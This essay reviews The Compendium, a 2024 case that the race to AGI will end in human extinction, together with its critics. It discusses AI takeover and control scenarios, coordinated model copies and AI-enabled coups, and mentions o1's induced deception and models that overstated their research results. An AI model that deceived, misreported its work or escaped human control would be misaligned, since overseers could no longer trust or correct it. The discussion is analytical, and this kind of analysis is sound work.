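# The Compendium (October 2024): its case against the race to AGI and how it was received

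## What The Compendium is and who wrote it

The Compendium is a long document about the risk that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi published it in late October 2024 as a website and a PDF. It focuses on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do any job a person can do at a computer. The authors think this race will end with everyone dead if nobody stops it.

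After an introduction, The Compendium covers the state of AI today, the nature of intelligence, AI catastrophe, AI safety, AI governance and the AGI race, and closes with things a reader can do. The authors first argue that the danger is real, then that neither researchers nor governments have it under control, before turning to the people they hold responsible.

Leahy, Alfour and colleagues wrote *The Compendium* to give readers who know nothing about AI a "coherent worldview". They acknowledged that most of their points had appeared before, but thought a single text connecting them was missing. They summarize their case in a few lines on the site's front page, where they warn that if companies create AIs that outsmart humanity, "it would be game over".

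They announced the document, though, on forums used by specialists. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum host technical discussions of AI risk, and the EA Forum belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them worry about AI. The first public feedback on a text for beginners therefore came largely from experts, which probably skewed it. When one reader complained that the extinction argument lacked detail, Leahy and colleagues replied that several people had told them this, and that very technical readers said it much more often than lay readers.

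### The authors and their organisations

In October 2024 Leahy was chief executive of Conjecture, a for-profit company in London that researches how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The EA Forum's entry on the company names Leahy, Alfour and Sid Black as its founders and gives 2022 as the founding year; other accounts give late 2021. Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, a collective of volunteers who built large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, and released them for anyone to use. Leahy, who now wants the race to AGI stopped, had also co-founded EleutherAI. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he took part in the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023 and has testified before Canada's House of Commons.

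Miotti led ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI. Scammell and Shimi had both worked at Conjecture. The five were longtime colleagues and allies, which helps to explain how they could agree on a whole worldview. But one of them saw governance differently from his co-authors, so he spoke only for himself when asked whether people should take government jobs.

At least two of the five authors now work on political campaigning, which the document's own reasoning supports. In March 2025, Leahy and Alfour were still Conjecture researchers when they discussed the document on Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Compendium* (2025), a podcast episode whose listing wrongly dates the text to 2023. According to Wikipedia, Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US Director of ControlAI. Miotti is still active at ControlAI too, and co-wrote its August 2026 newsletter,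 Bilge's *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*. A month later, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) made the demand for a ban in TIME magazine.

### Why they wrote it

Leahy explained the project a few weeks after publication in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024). When the interviewer introduced him as the author, Leahy objected that this was "very generous". He said the idea had been his and he had brought in the others, but all four had contributed important parts and he had probably not done the most.

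He gave three reasons for writing. The arguments about AI risk were scattered across blog posts and interviews, often in obscure parts of the internet, and he wanted them in one place. The people making these arguments also wrote for each other, using a lot of jargon and relying on philosophical assumptions that he thought an ordinary reader didn't need. Finally, he believed nobody had made some criticisms plainly enough in public, because the people best placed to make them had conflicts of interest.

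That last reason shapes much of The Compendium. Asked for an example, Leahy conceded that someone had surely said it all before, then described a scene that he says recurs in Washington. People from the AI safety world tell policymakers that AI may kill everybody, the alarmed policymakers ask whether they should ban it, and the safety people say no. Leahy attributes this to a split in the AI safety movement between two camps that mistake each other for allies. One wants to prevent AGI, and the other is content for someone to build it as long as the right people are in charge. He told the Future of Life Institute that he wanted to "drive a wedge" between them. He argued that two factions can't negotiate if they don't know they are factions, and that an open quarrel at least lets each side know what the other wants. He thinks no private company should be building AGI in the foreseeable future,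 and that whether humanity ever builds it should be decided democratically.

Leahy said he could make such criticisms because he was independent and his money "doesn't really depend on anyone". This is too strong, because Conjecture, the company he was running, had taken about $10 million in venture capital. The EA Forum lists seven investors, including Andrej Karpathy, Daniel Gross and Sam Bankman-Fried, who are surprising backers given what The Compendium argues. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI. Gross had co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only declared product is safe superintelligence, a few months before The Compendium came out. Bankman-Fried ran FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and in the same interview Leahy included FTX among the groups around the movement he was attacking.

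None of this is evidence that an investor influenced the text, which is hardly what one would expect if one had. An investor who has already paid also has less leverage than a foundation deciding on next year's grant. A narrower version of the claim seems right. The list includes neither an AGI company nor Open Philanthropy, the foundation that has paid for a large share of AI safety work, so Leahy could criticise both without criticising a funder on that list, which many people in AI safety could not do with their own funders.

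### The basic terms

Four terms carry the argument, and three of them mark stages of increasing power.

The Compendium defines *AGI* as AI that can do every task a human can do on a computer. The definition concerns only what a system can do, so an AGI need not be conscious, think the way people do, or perform physical tasks. Since AI research is computer work, an AGI could by definition do the research that leads to its own successor, and much of the later argument depends on this. The usage is not entirely consistent, because in their summary Leahy and colleagues also describe AGI as an intelligence that exceeds that of humans, which sets the bar higher. The argument relies on the computer-task definition.

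*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human, and eventually more capable than humanity as a whole. The Compendium calls the next stage *godlike AI*, at which people could not resist whatever the AI did. "Godlike" refers to this gap in power and is not a theological claim. The stages are worth distinguishing because someone can reasonably expect AGI soon and still doubt that godlike AI follows from it.

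*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals and principles that people intend. Most researchers use the word for the technical problem of getting a particular system to do what its makers or users want. The Compendium also uses it for a much older problem: people, cultures and countries want incompatible things, and someone would have to reconcile these before a very powerful AI could serve them all. Under this broader definition, even a perfectly obedient AI would leave much of the problem unsolved.

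The choice of terms also affects what governments are being asked to do. The Compendium objects to the race for AGI itself. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of the campaign that Leahy and Miotti now work for, calls for a ban on developing *superintelligent* AI, which is one stage beyond AGI. The two demands are nearly the same in practice if the step from AGI to superintelligence is as quick as The Compendium predicts, but they are quite different policies if it is slow.

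### Other texts of that autumn

Two other long texts about the future of AI came out in October 2024. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti wrote with several others, proposes laws and international agreements to keep anyone from building superintelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes how much good powerful AI could do, including improving health and reducing poverty, if its risks can be managed.

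The Compendium is close in outlook to *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan that several of The Compendium's authors supported. One of them said that the plan works backwards from what it would take to stop superintelligence, while The Compendium starts from what a reader could do today. Amodei's essay is a good example of the outlook that The Compendium directly opposes. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leahy named Amodei among the people who believe they must build AGI themselves to bring about a good future.

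### Corrections and later versions

Leahy and colleagues called The Compendium a "living document" and promised to keep revising it as they learned more. They numbered it like software, with the launch text as version 1 and small fixes released as patches or minor updates, and they spoke of a version 2 with more content.

Readers found factual slips within days, most of them in the chapter on the state of AI today. A footnote compared the $43,000 cost of training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in 2019 with a current cost of $20. A commenter pointed out that the two prices were for models of different sizes. The $43,000 model had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the $20 model had 124 million. Training the larger one again would cost about $250, so the cost had fallen roughly 170-fold rather than more than 2,000-fold. Leahy and colleagues thanked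 the commenter, fixed the footnote in a patch, and said their point still stood. It does, since a 170-fold fall in five years is still dramatic.

The same revisions corrected a typo and a claim that the first cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used to train AI, would go online later in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI had already switched one on in September, and Microsoft had probably done so in May.

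The Compendium was further off on electricity. It named power consumption as the most likely obstacle to further growth, and put the needs of the data centres that train AI at up to the yearly consumption of 1,000 average American households. A commenter calculated that a cluster of 100,000 chips, which draws about 150 megawatts, uses as much power as some 121,000 households averaging 1.23 kilowatts each. The authors may have meant the total energy used to train one model, but the commenter estimated this at 3,800 households' yearly use for Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, which is still well above the published figure. The authors promised to check the sums and update the text if the commenter was right. Like the error about GPT-2, this one favoured their case for urgency, because it made an obstacle that might slow the race look far smaller than it was.

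Leahy and colleagues had posted the same announcement on the EA Forum. A reader there could not make sense of a footnote that gave a training cost per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads), because the cost depends on the model's size and how efficiently the chips run. Another reader, on LessWrong, objected to a sentence about deceptive behaviour in OpenAI's o1 model, because testers had induced the deception to see what the model could do. The authors said they would reread the sources and probably change the wording.

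A reader suggested softening the prologue, which quotes the line about evil triumphing when good people do nothing, because it could imply that AI developers mean harm. Leahy and colleagues declined, saying that the adversarial tone was deliberate and that they would wait to see whether it put people off.

The plans for version 2 were more substantial. Just before launch, the authors had cut a closing section on how their recommended actions would add up to preventing extinction, because they couldn't explain it well enough in time. One of them said the next version should suggest bigger projects for people who already know the field. The changes the authors reported as finished in these exchanges were all small (the GPT-2 footnote, the chip cluster and the typing error) and altered some supporting facts but not the argument.

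### The argument in brief

In The Compendium, Leahy and colleagues argue that companies are closing in on AGI by putting money and computing power into a method that already works, and that their main constraint is resources, not a missing insight. Since no theory of intelligence can predict where this progress will stop, they consider the best guide to be AI's record of overtaking people at one task after another. Once AI can do everything a person can do on a computer, they argue, it can do AI research, and it will then advance quickly to superintelligence and later to godlike power. They say humans will be unable to control such systems, which will reshape the world and destroy humanity out of indifference, much as humans have destroyed other species. Preventing this would, in their view, take scientific breakthroughs, enormous sums and probably more time than there is. They argue that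 present safety research and regulation will not be enough, partly because the companies in the race have drawn so much of both to their side. They say the race is driven by a belief that whoever builds AGI first will gain extreme power, and that to survive, people must oppose that belief, stop the race and build global institutions capable of governing the technology.

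## The argument that AGI leads to extinction

Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Resources such as chips, electricity and data limit AI progress, and missing insights do not.
2. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that could show where progress will stop, so the trend is the best guide.
3. AGI can, by definition, do AI research.
4. AGI will therefore lead quickly to superintelligence, and later to godlike AI.
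5. Godlike AI will reshape the world with no regard for people.
6. Making such an AI care about what people want is too hard a problem to solve in the time left.

Most critics on LessWrong challenged the claims about indifference and alignment. Those seem like the right claims to challenge, because the prediction that AI would keep improving has held up well since 2024.

### Why progress should continue

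Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that developers grow modern AI instead of writing it. In ordinary software, every new feature adds complexity until nobody can safely change the program. His example was the Oracle database. A former employee described it as some 20 million lines of code, so tangled that a small change means days of automated tests and thousands of failures to fix. Neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots, seem to avoid this problem. They usually improve when developers add data and chips, even though the developers don't understand the result. Leahy concluded that AI can become extremely powerful while still full of faults that nobody can find.

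The first premise is only that companies can probably reach AGI without new insights, by spending more. In Leahy's view, insights would still help a great deal. In the same interview, he said he was fairly sure that undiscovered algorithms exist that are at least ten times, and perhaps a million times, more efficient than current methods. He also thought a lucky group of hackers could already build AGI with the tools of 2024.

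The Compendium's figure for electricity, the yearly consumption of 1,000 average US households, was far too low. A commenter corrected it by calculating from the power draw of an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, which is about 1,500 watts including the machinery around it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses the same wattage in a worked example. A cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore draws 150 megawatts, as much as about 121,000 households that each use 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year.

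If the authors meant the energy for training one model, it equals a chip's power divided by the number of useful calculations it does per second, multiplied by the number of calculations in the training run. An H100 at 40% of its capacity does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, which at 1,500 watts comes to 3.75 × 10⁻¹² joules per calculation. Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ calculations, or 1.5 × 10¹⁴ joules (41 million kilowatt-hours). The commenter also made the same estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which took about half as many calculations.

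| Reading | Power per chip | Result | Average US households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 100,000 H100s | 1,500 W | 150 MW | 121,000 |
| Power of the 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3 405B | 1,500 W | 24 MW | 19,000 |
| Energy to train Llama 3 405B | 1,500 W | 41 million kWh | 3,800 for a year |
| Energy to train GPT-4 on the older A100 chips | 400 W | 18.5 million kWh | 1,700 for a year |
| Energy to train GPT-4 on H100s | 700 W | 9.7 million kWh | 900 for a year |

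The last row comes close to supporting the figure of 1,000, but it assumes newer chips than the ones OpenAI used and leaves out the electricity that the rest of the data centre consumes. The relevant quantity is also power, not energy, because The Compendium was discussing what might stop AI from growing, and a grid has to deliver power at every moment, however long a training run lasts. Companies have since planned for far more power. Epoch AI lists a planned 2.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, which would supply about 1.8 million households. The Compendium badly underestimated this obstacle, but may still have been right that it wouldn't stop anyone soon.

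Their cost figures tended in the same direction. Besides the GPT-2 comparison, which they promised to change in the next minor update, they cited an estimate by the investor Paul Graham that the price of training to a given level of performance had fallen 100-fold in each of the previous two years. A commenter doubted this, noting that at that rate GPT-4, if it cost $100 million to train, would cost $10,000 by March 2025.

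The second premise rests on ignorance, as Leahy admits. He thinks a real science of intelligence would let someone prove how intelligent a system must be to drive a car. The nearest thing he knows of is a proof that a program sorting n items by comparing them needs at least roughly n log n steps. For almost any other task, nobody can prove anything similar. Scaling laws predict how far a model's error will fall as its makers add data and computing power, but nobody can use them to work out how low the error must be for a model to drive. Leahy calls these laws alchemy. Poggio and Gabrieli (2026), two MIT researchers, are more generous and compare AI today to electricity between Volta in 1800 and Maxwell in 1864, when people could build useful electrical devices but had no theory of them.

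Without a theory, though, nobody can show that the trend will continue either. Extending a curve without knowing what produces it is only a reasonable default, yet Leahy and colleagues call most of the debate over whether AGI is possible "rooted in pseudoscience". There may also be no single gap for AI to close. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others. If so, the number of tests AI has passed is a poor guide to what remains. AGI has to manage every computer task, so when it arrives depends on the tasks that take AI longest to master.

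Leahy's interviewer raised a version of this worry, recalling a decision at 18 not to get a driving licence because self-driving cars seemed so close. Leahy replied that a technology halfway there on an exponential curve is one doubling from the end, and that driverless taxis now work in San Francisco. His arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the last tasks lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, which the sceptic doubts.

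So far the trend has supported Leahy's view. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. This length was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so this is weaker evidence about other things people do on computers.

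### From AGI to superintelligence

Leahy expects superintelligence within six months of AGI. He doesn't assume that the first AGI would be much cleverer than a person, but because it would be software, its owner could copy it onto millions of chips, run each copy faster than a human thinks, and pass anything one copy learned to all the others. ControlAI's *The Race to AGI* adds a historical argument that humanity became more capable through better tools, larger groups and better methods, all of which AI can use. This makes Leahy's forecast more plausible, because a huge, tireless workforce of ordinary ability might be enough for it to come true.

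But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that resources are the bottleneck. If chips and power limit AI progress today, a million new researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments, and thinking faster wouldn't increase the power supply. They could get round this by finding much more efficient algorithms, which Leahy thinks exist, but then the fast takeoff would depend on insights after all. The Compendium's chapter on alignment nonetheless describes AI going from roughly humanity's level to beyond every scientific frontier within weeks or months. One commenter thought such a jump possible but was very unsure of it, which seems a reasonable view.

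Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI can do much of the engineering in AI research before it can invent new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

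None of this refutes the premise, because an AI that can't invent a training method isn't yet AGI in The Compendium's sense. But it does suggest that AI is taking over AI research from humans piece by piece, which would give people more warning than if AGI arrived suddenly. How much more depends on how long AI remains unable to invent training methods, which nobody can predict well.

### Why it would kill everyone

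The claim that godlike AI would cause extinction is the thinnest part of the argument. Several commenters complained that The Compendium gives no detailed reason for it, and one suggested that the summary should admit this. The Compendium mostly offers the principle that "powerful entities control weaker ones" and a comparison with the Holocene extinction, the loss of species since the last ice age that humans have largely caused. People mostly had nothing against the animals they wiped out, but wanted the land or the meat. ControlAI instead uses the example of ants that die when contractors build a house on top of them.

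A commenter responded to the comparison by pointing out that as humans grew more intelligent, they also created zoos and nature reserves, and that some now work on bringing back the mammoth. This isn't very reassuring, since the reserves came late and few people would want to live in one, but it does show that the comparison can't support the premise alone. Humans had the power both to destroy other species and to protect them, and which they did depended on what they cared about. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay, pairs thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with historical precedents. It is a good answer to anyone who calls the dangers fantasy, but it has the same limit, because precedents can't show how likely the dangers are.

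A sceptic needs a reason to expect that AI won't care about people. One commenter noted that today's chatbots know a good deal about human values and usually act as if they shared them, and asked why a small mismatch should grow into indifference as the system gains power. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* gives a better answer than The Compendium. Companies are likely to build superhuman agents that pursue goals in the real world, and nobody can reliably specify those goals or verify them. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot with slightly wrong goals can complain, but if nobody can correct a superhuman agent, people could lose whatever its goals left out.

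Even this doesn't show that the goals would be wrong enough to kill everyone. Another commenter thought the whole picture was out of date, because current AI systems behave in a fairly humanlike way and don't pursue a single objective regardless of the consequences. The commenter also denied that the powerful always control the weak, since a small man can drive an enormous dump truck, and most generals with enough force to overthrow their governments don't. The commenter saw no reason why people couldn't control a powerful AI too.

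A reader replied that a coup takes coordination. An American general who ordered one would fail, because subordinates would report the order instead of carrying it out. Someone else used the same argument against the idea of an AI takeover. A billion copies of some future GPT-7 would also have to organise, avoid detection and hold on to power, they argued, so treating them as one agent is a mistake. *Why intelligence isn't a thing* supports this view, describing today's AI as a pool of resources with no distinct entity in it.

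The best answer to this was that copies of a model share nearly the same values, and whoever controls them can update them all at once, which no commander can do with a human army. Others said they feared a single agent that improves itself until it needs no allies, and had never worried about a billion copies agreeing on a plot. The copying argument seems strong as a case that copies could coordinate, but weaker as a case that they would turn against people, because copies that all had the goal of obeying people would coordinate just as easily on that.

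Human control of AI may be less reassuring than the dump truck analogy suggests, even if it works. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and so no longer need human supporters. Coups by generals fail partly because people can refuse to take part, and perfectly obedient AI would remove that check. This differs from the catastrophe in The Compendium because someone would still be in control, but it weakens the analogy with well-behaved armies.

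There was also disagreement about whether a takeover would happen at all. The commenter who had raised the billion copies expected AI to end up with most of the world's wealth and power, but lawfully and gradually. AI systems might acquire rights and work through existing institutions. People could enhance their own minds, or keep a place through trade and legal tradition. Stray dogs have no such place among humans, but AI systems would inherit laws that humans wrote.

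Critics of this view said that trade protects the weaker party only while the stronger one wants something from it. Once an AI company can build another machine for less than it costs to employ a person, they argued, it has no use for human labour but may still want the land, as English landlords did when they enclosed the commons. Another reply was that unless someone had already come close to solving alignment, AI would not obey laws it could profit from breaking. The gradualist conceded that human influence might decline until people were at the mercy of beings who didn't share their desires. After that concession, the two sides disagreed more about how fast and how violent the change would be than about who would end up in charge.

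Leahy seems to hold the claim of literal extinction less firmly than the document's main claim suggests. He told the interviewer that with an uncontrolled superintelligence humanity would lose all influence over the future, "whether we die immediately or we hang around for a little bit". The distinction matters for estimates of the danger. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds, and that some people who talk of "doom" mean human extinction while others include lesser disasters. The premises make a decent case that people could lose control, but concluding that everyone would die takes a further argument, which the authors said they were working on.

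### Whether alignment can come in time

Leahy argues that a superintelligence would determine the future, so human wishes would matter only if they shaped what it does. He grants that people could work towards this in small steps, with everyone stopping after each new model until researchers understood every part of it. He thinks companies instead take the largest step they can get away with, like someone who makes explosives by mixing chemicals as fast as possible. ControlAI estimates that a solution would take decades and trillions of dollars, compared with a couple of hundred million invested so far. These numbers are guesses, because nobody knows how to estimate the cost of solving a problem like this.

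The Compendium defines alignment broadly, to include reconciling people's conflicting values, which accounts for part of the difficulty. A commenter thought this unnecessary because developers could align an AI to a constitution with procedures for settling conflicts and for amending itself. Countries already get by this way without agreeing on everything. Someone would still have to write the constitution, but that is a more familiar problem than settling all of moral philosophy. The Compendium also counts predicting the consequences of an AI's actions as part of alignment. The commenter suggested asking the AI itself, which helps only if it answers honestly.

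It is harder to establish whether an AI would follow its constitution. Developers commonly train models by having people rate their answers and rewarding the answers that score well. The Compendium dismisses such methods as "whack-a-mole", arguing that they teach a system to hide a problem without fixing its cause. Leahy compared such a system to a dog that begs one owner for breakfast after the other has already fed it. The dog has learned to do what gets it food, whether or not that is honest.

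A commenter objected that good behaviour carries over to new situations in practice. A researcher who had worked on the question replied by citing three papers from that autumn, in which chatbots that refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out when given tools. The first commenter pointed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had refused in 85% of cases, and suspected that weaker models failed to understand the consequences. The researcher agreed that some smarter models did better but still found the gap worrying.

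Later work partly supports both sides. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut a model's own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite a different task. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test raised its score but did not improve its results on separate audits, as the whack-a-mole charge predicts. The charge therefore holds against the crudest method but looks too sweeping as a verdict on all training. However, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The good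 results may therefore be hard to reproduce in the situations that matter.

AI could also do the alignment research itself. The Compendium replies that people would have to check the work, like "a group of preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins", and that verifying a single breakthrough would take years. A commenter found this hand-wavy and instead expected smart scientists to review somewhat smarter ones, who would have to show all their reasoning and be tested in extreme situations. The commenter's scenario is more plausible if progress is gradual, as the evidence on AI research so far suggests. It also depends on the models actually writing their reasoning down.

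AI agents have since begun to do such research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic work on ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is an impressive result on problems where a score shows whether a fix has worked.

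AI is much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time. Chance is 50%, and the paper estimates that humans would score 77%. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one below it. For now, people have to do the judging. The concern *The Compendium* raises about checking will apply even without a million Einsteins if AI produces research much faster than people can assess it.

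## The five groups said to drive the race, and the charge against safety work

If AGI would kill everyone, it would also kill the people building it, so The Compendium has to explain why they keep building it. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that money alone doesn't explain the race, because until the recent hype a hard-nosed Wall Street analyst would have found the investment senseless. He thinks the race also has an ideological, almost religious side.

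The early history supports him. *Timeline of the AGI Movement*, a 2026 history for Buddhists interested in AI, traces the AGI companies back to a small circle of people who took ideas from science fiction seriously in the 1990s and discussed them on mailing lists. One of them, Shane Legg, co-founded DeepMind in 2010, twelve years before ChatGPT gave AI a mass market. The company aimed to build general-purpose AI and had money from Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. This history draws on The Compendium, so it isn't independent support, but it also draws on critics who think AGI is largely a fantasy, and they agree with The Compendium about the sequence of events.

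### The five groups

Leahy sorts the people in the race by what they want. *Utopists* think that AGI could bring about a wonderful future and that they must build it themselves because they are the good guys. He puts Anthropic in this group, along with Amodei, Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI's former chief scientist), many people at OpenAI, and many effective altruists. *Big Tech* companies want power and understand that AI is a source of it, whether or not they believe in utopia. Leahy's examples are Microsoft, which backed OpenAI; Amazon, which backed Anthropic; and Google, which owns DeepMind.

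*Accelerationists* believe that technology is good in itself and that anything that slows it down must therefore be bad. Leahy named nobody, but the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen fits the description. According to Prospect, his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" criticises people who fear the pace of AI development, including those concerned with "tech ethics" or the precautionary principle.

*Zealots* want AI to replace humanity, because they consider it a superior species or think humans deserve to die. Leahy says there are few of them, but counts Google's co-founder Larry Page and the AI scientists Rich Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber among them. His evidence about Page is that Page called Musk a speciesist for saying he didn't want AI to wipe out humans. Leahy presents this as established fact, but it is weak evidence for such a serious claim, because it is Musk's account of a private argument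 and Musk went on to co-found OpenAI as a competitor to Google.

*Opportunists*, finally, follow money and power wherever they appear. Before AI, they were in blockchain.

Leahy says the groups overlap a lot and the split is only a useful simplification. The caveat matters because he sorts people by motive, which outsiders can rarely observe. The groups are most useful for predicting how someone will react to pressure. Leahy calls Big Tech "more evil" than the Utopists but also more predictable, which makes it easier to regulate. The Utopists worry him more because they can use a good enough utopia to justify almost anything that gets them there faster.

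Leahy also thought Big Tech was taking over. The Utopists had started the race in small companies, but training became so expensive that they needed rich partners, who by 2024 supplied most of the resources. He compared this to Microsoft's old strategy of embracing a competitor's technology, extending it and then extinguishing the competitor. He suspected that Microsoft was trying to get rid of OpenAI now that it had what it needed. His interviewer had heard that it was OpenAI that was trying to leave the partnership, and Leahy agreed that outsiders didn't understand the power struggle. Asked whether profit-minded owners might be more cautious, he said they would be less dangerous if AGI were far off. But if it was close and the Utopists had convinced them of that, he thought the combination was worse than either alone.

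Big Tech has not taken over Anthropic, at least. Kahn (2026) reported in August that the company was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, so it looks more as if a Utopist company has grown into a large technology company. That revenue also weakens the claim that money can't explain the race. Ideology may well have been necessary to start it, but by 2026 companies had clear financial reasons to stay in.

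The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres grouped many of the same people differently in a 2024 paper. According to Torres's summary in *TESCREAL*, the AGI race grew out of a single movement made up of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose initials give the movement its name. Torres traces the movement's roots to Russian Cosmism in the 19th century and eugenics in the 20th.

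Gebru and Torres therefore put people who build AGI and many of those who warn about it in the same family, whereas The Compendium tries to separate them. Rationalists and effective altruists also made up much of the document's first audience. But a shared ancestry doesn't settle who is right about the danger, and The Compendium's distinction is more useful to a policymaker who wants to know which of these people would support a ban. The AI Now Institute worries instead that talk about AGI "adds a veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already exists. The Compendium is open to that criticism too, although it insists that people can stop the race.

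### Incentives, selection and the tobacco comparison

Leahy argues that most bad things happen because of the system people are in, and he doesn't think most people in the race are wicked. The system rewards companies for racing, he says, and if one drops out, somebody who cares less about the risk takes its place. He must mean short-term rewards such as money and influence, since he thinks nobody profits in the end.

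The staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are also self-selected, because anyone worried enough about AGI to refuse to build it would leave. Leahy compares those who stay to the head of an oil company who says climate change isn't a big problem. Leahy learns nothing from the executive's opinion, because nobody who thought otherwise would have got the job.

This is a good reason to discount optimism from inside the companies. But people who campaign against AGI have also selected themselves, so their pessimism deserves a similar discount. Self-selection also doesn't explain why some insiders say the danger is real. In 2023, leaders of major AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A warning about one's own product, made against one's commercial interest, is better evidence than an oil executive's reassurances.

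Leahy thinks the same incentives operate between countries. He accuses Anthropic, the foundation Open Philanthropy and parts of the think tank RAND of promoting an "entente" strategy, in which the US has to reach AGI before China. In his account, the Utopists first started companies, then won over Big Tech, and are now trying to win over the state. Leahy and colleagues correctly predicted in 2024 that the race would soon have "the support of nations". The US government opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. The Utopists probably weren't the only cause, since China had set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 after a DeepMind program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

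Leahy denies that such a race is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. He says that if China builds AGI, everyone dies, and if the US races too, everyone dies slightly sooner, so the US gains nothing. This is correct if nobody could control a rushed AGI. But a government that thinks the winner has a one-in-five chance of keeping control may decide that winning is worth the extra danger. Leahy's argument therefore depends on his pessimism about alignment, and is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't share it.

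He is harsher about how the companies talk to governments. He says they follow the same playbook as tobacco, asbestos and oil companies, avoiding engagement with critics and spreading doubt until everyone is confused. A company using this playbook asks for more studies and another committee, offers voluntary commitments, and warns against acting hastily. These tactics delay action, which is all a company that profits from the status quo needs. He told the interviewer, "There is no way that a corporation wants to actually get regulated."

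Leahy's main example is OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who testified before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. In Leahy's version, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a line Altman had written in 2015 about superhuman AI threatening humanity's survival, and said he assumed Altman was referring to jobs. Altman replied that this was exactly what he had meant.

The US Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, shows a different exchange. Blumenthal quoted Altman as calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He added that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he called his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. Altman replied that he expected a significant impact on jobs but better jobs in the end, and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". He neither said that he had meant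 jobs in 2015 nor corrected Blumenthal.

Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then said he didn't believe Altman's worst fear was employment, and pointed out that Altman had not revealed what it was. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He didn't mention extinction in that answer.

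Leahy made up the most damning line, presumably working from memory, and left out the second answer. A weaker version of his complaint still holds. A senator quoted Altman's 2015 warning about human extinction to him and suggested it might be about unemployment. Even when Marcus pressed the point, Altman answered so generally that a listener could easily have missed what the warning said.

Altman's record on regulation only partly fits the playbook. At the same hearing, he proposed a federal agency to license and audit AI models, as Fortune (2025) recalled. Two years later, he was one of four executives who urged senators to take a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called a notable shift. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that it came out the day after a White House executive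 order on advanced AI. This record is consistent with a company trying to write its own rules, but also with one following the political mood.

### The charge against safety work

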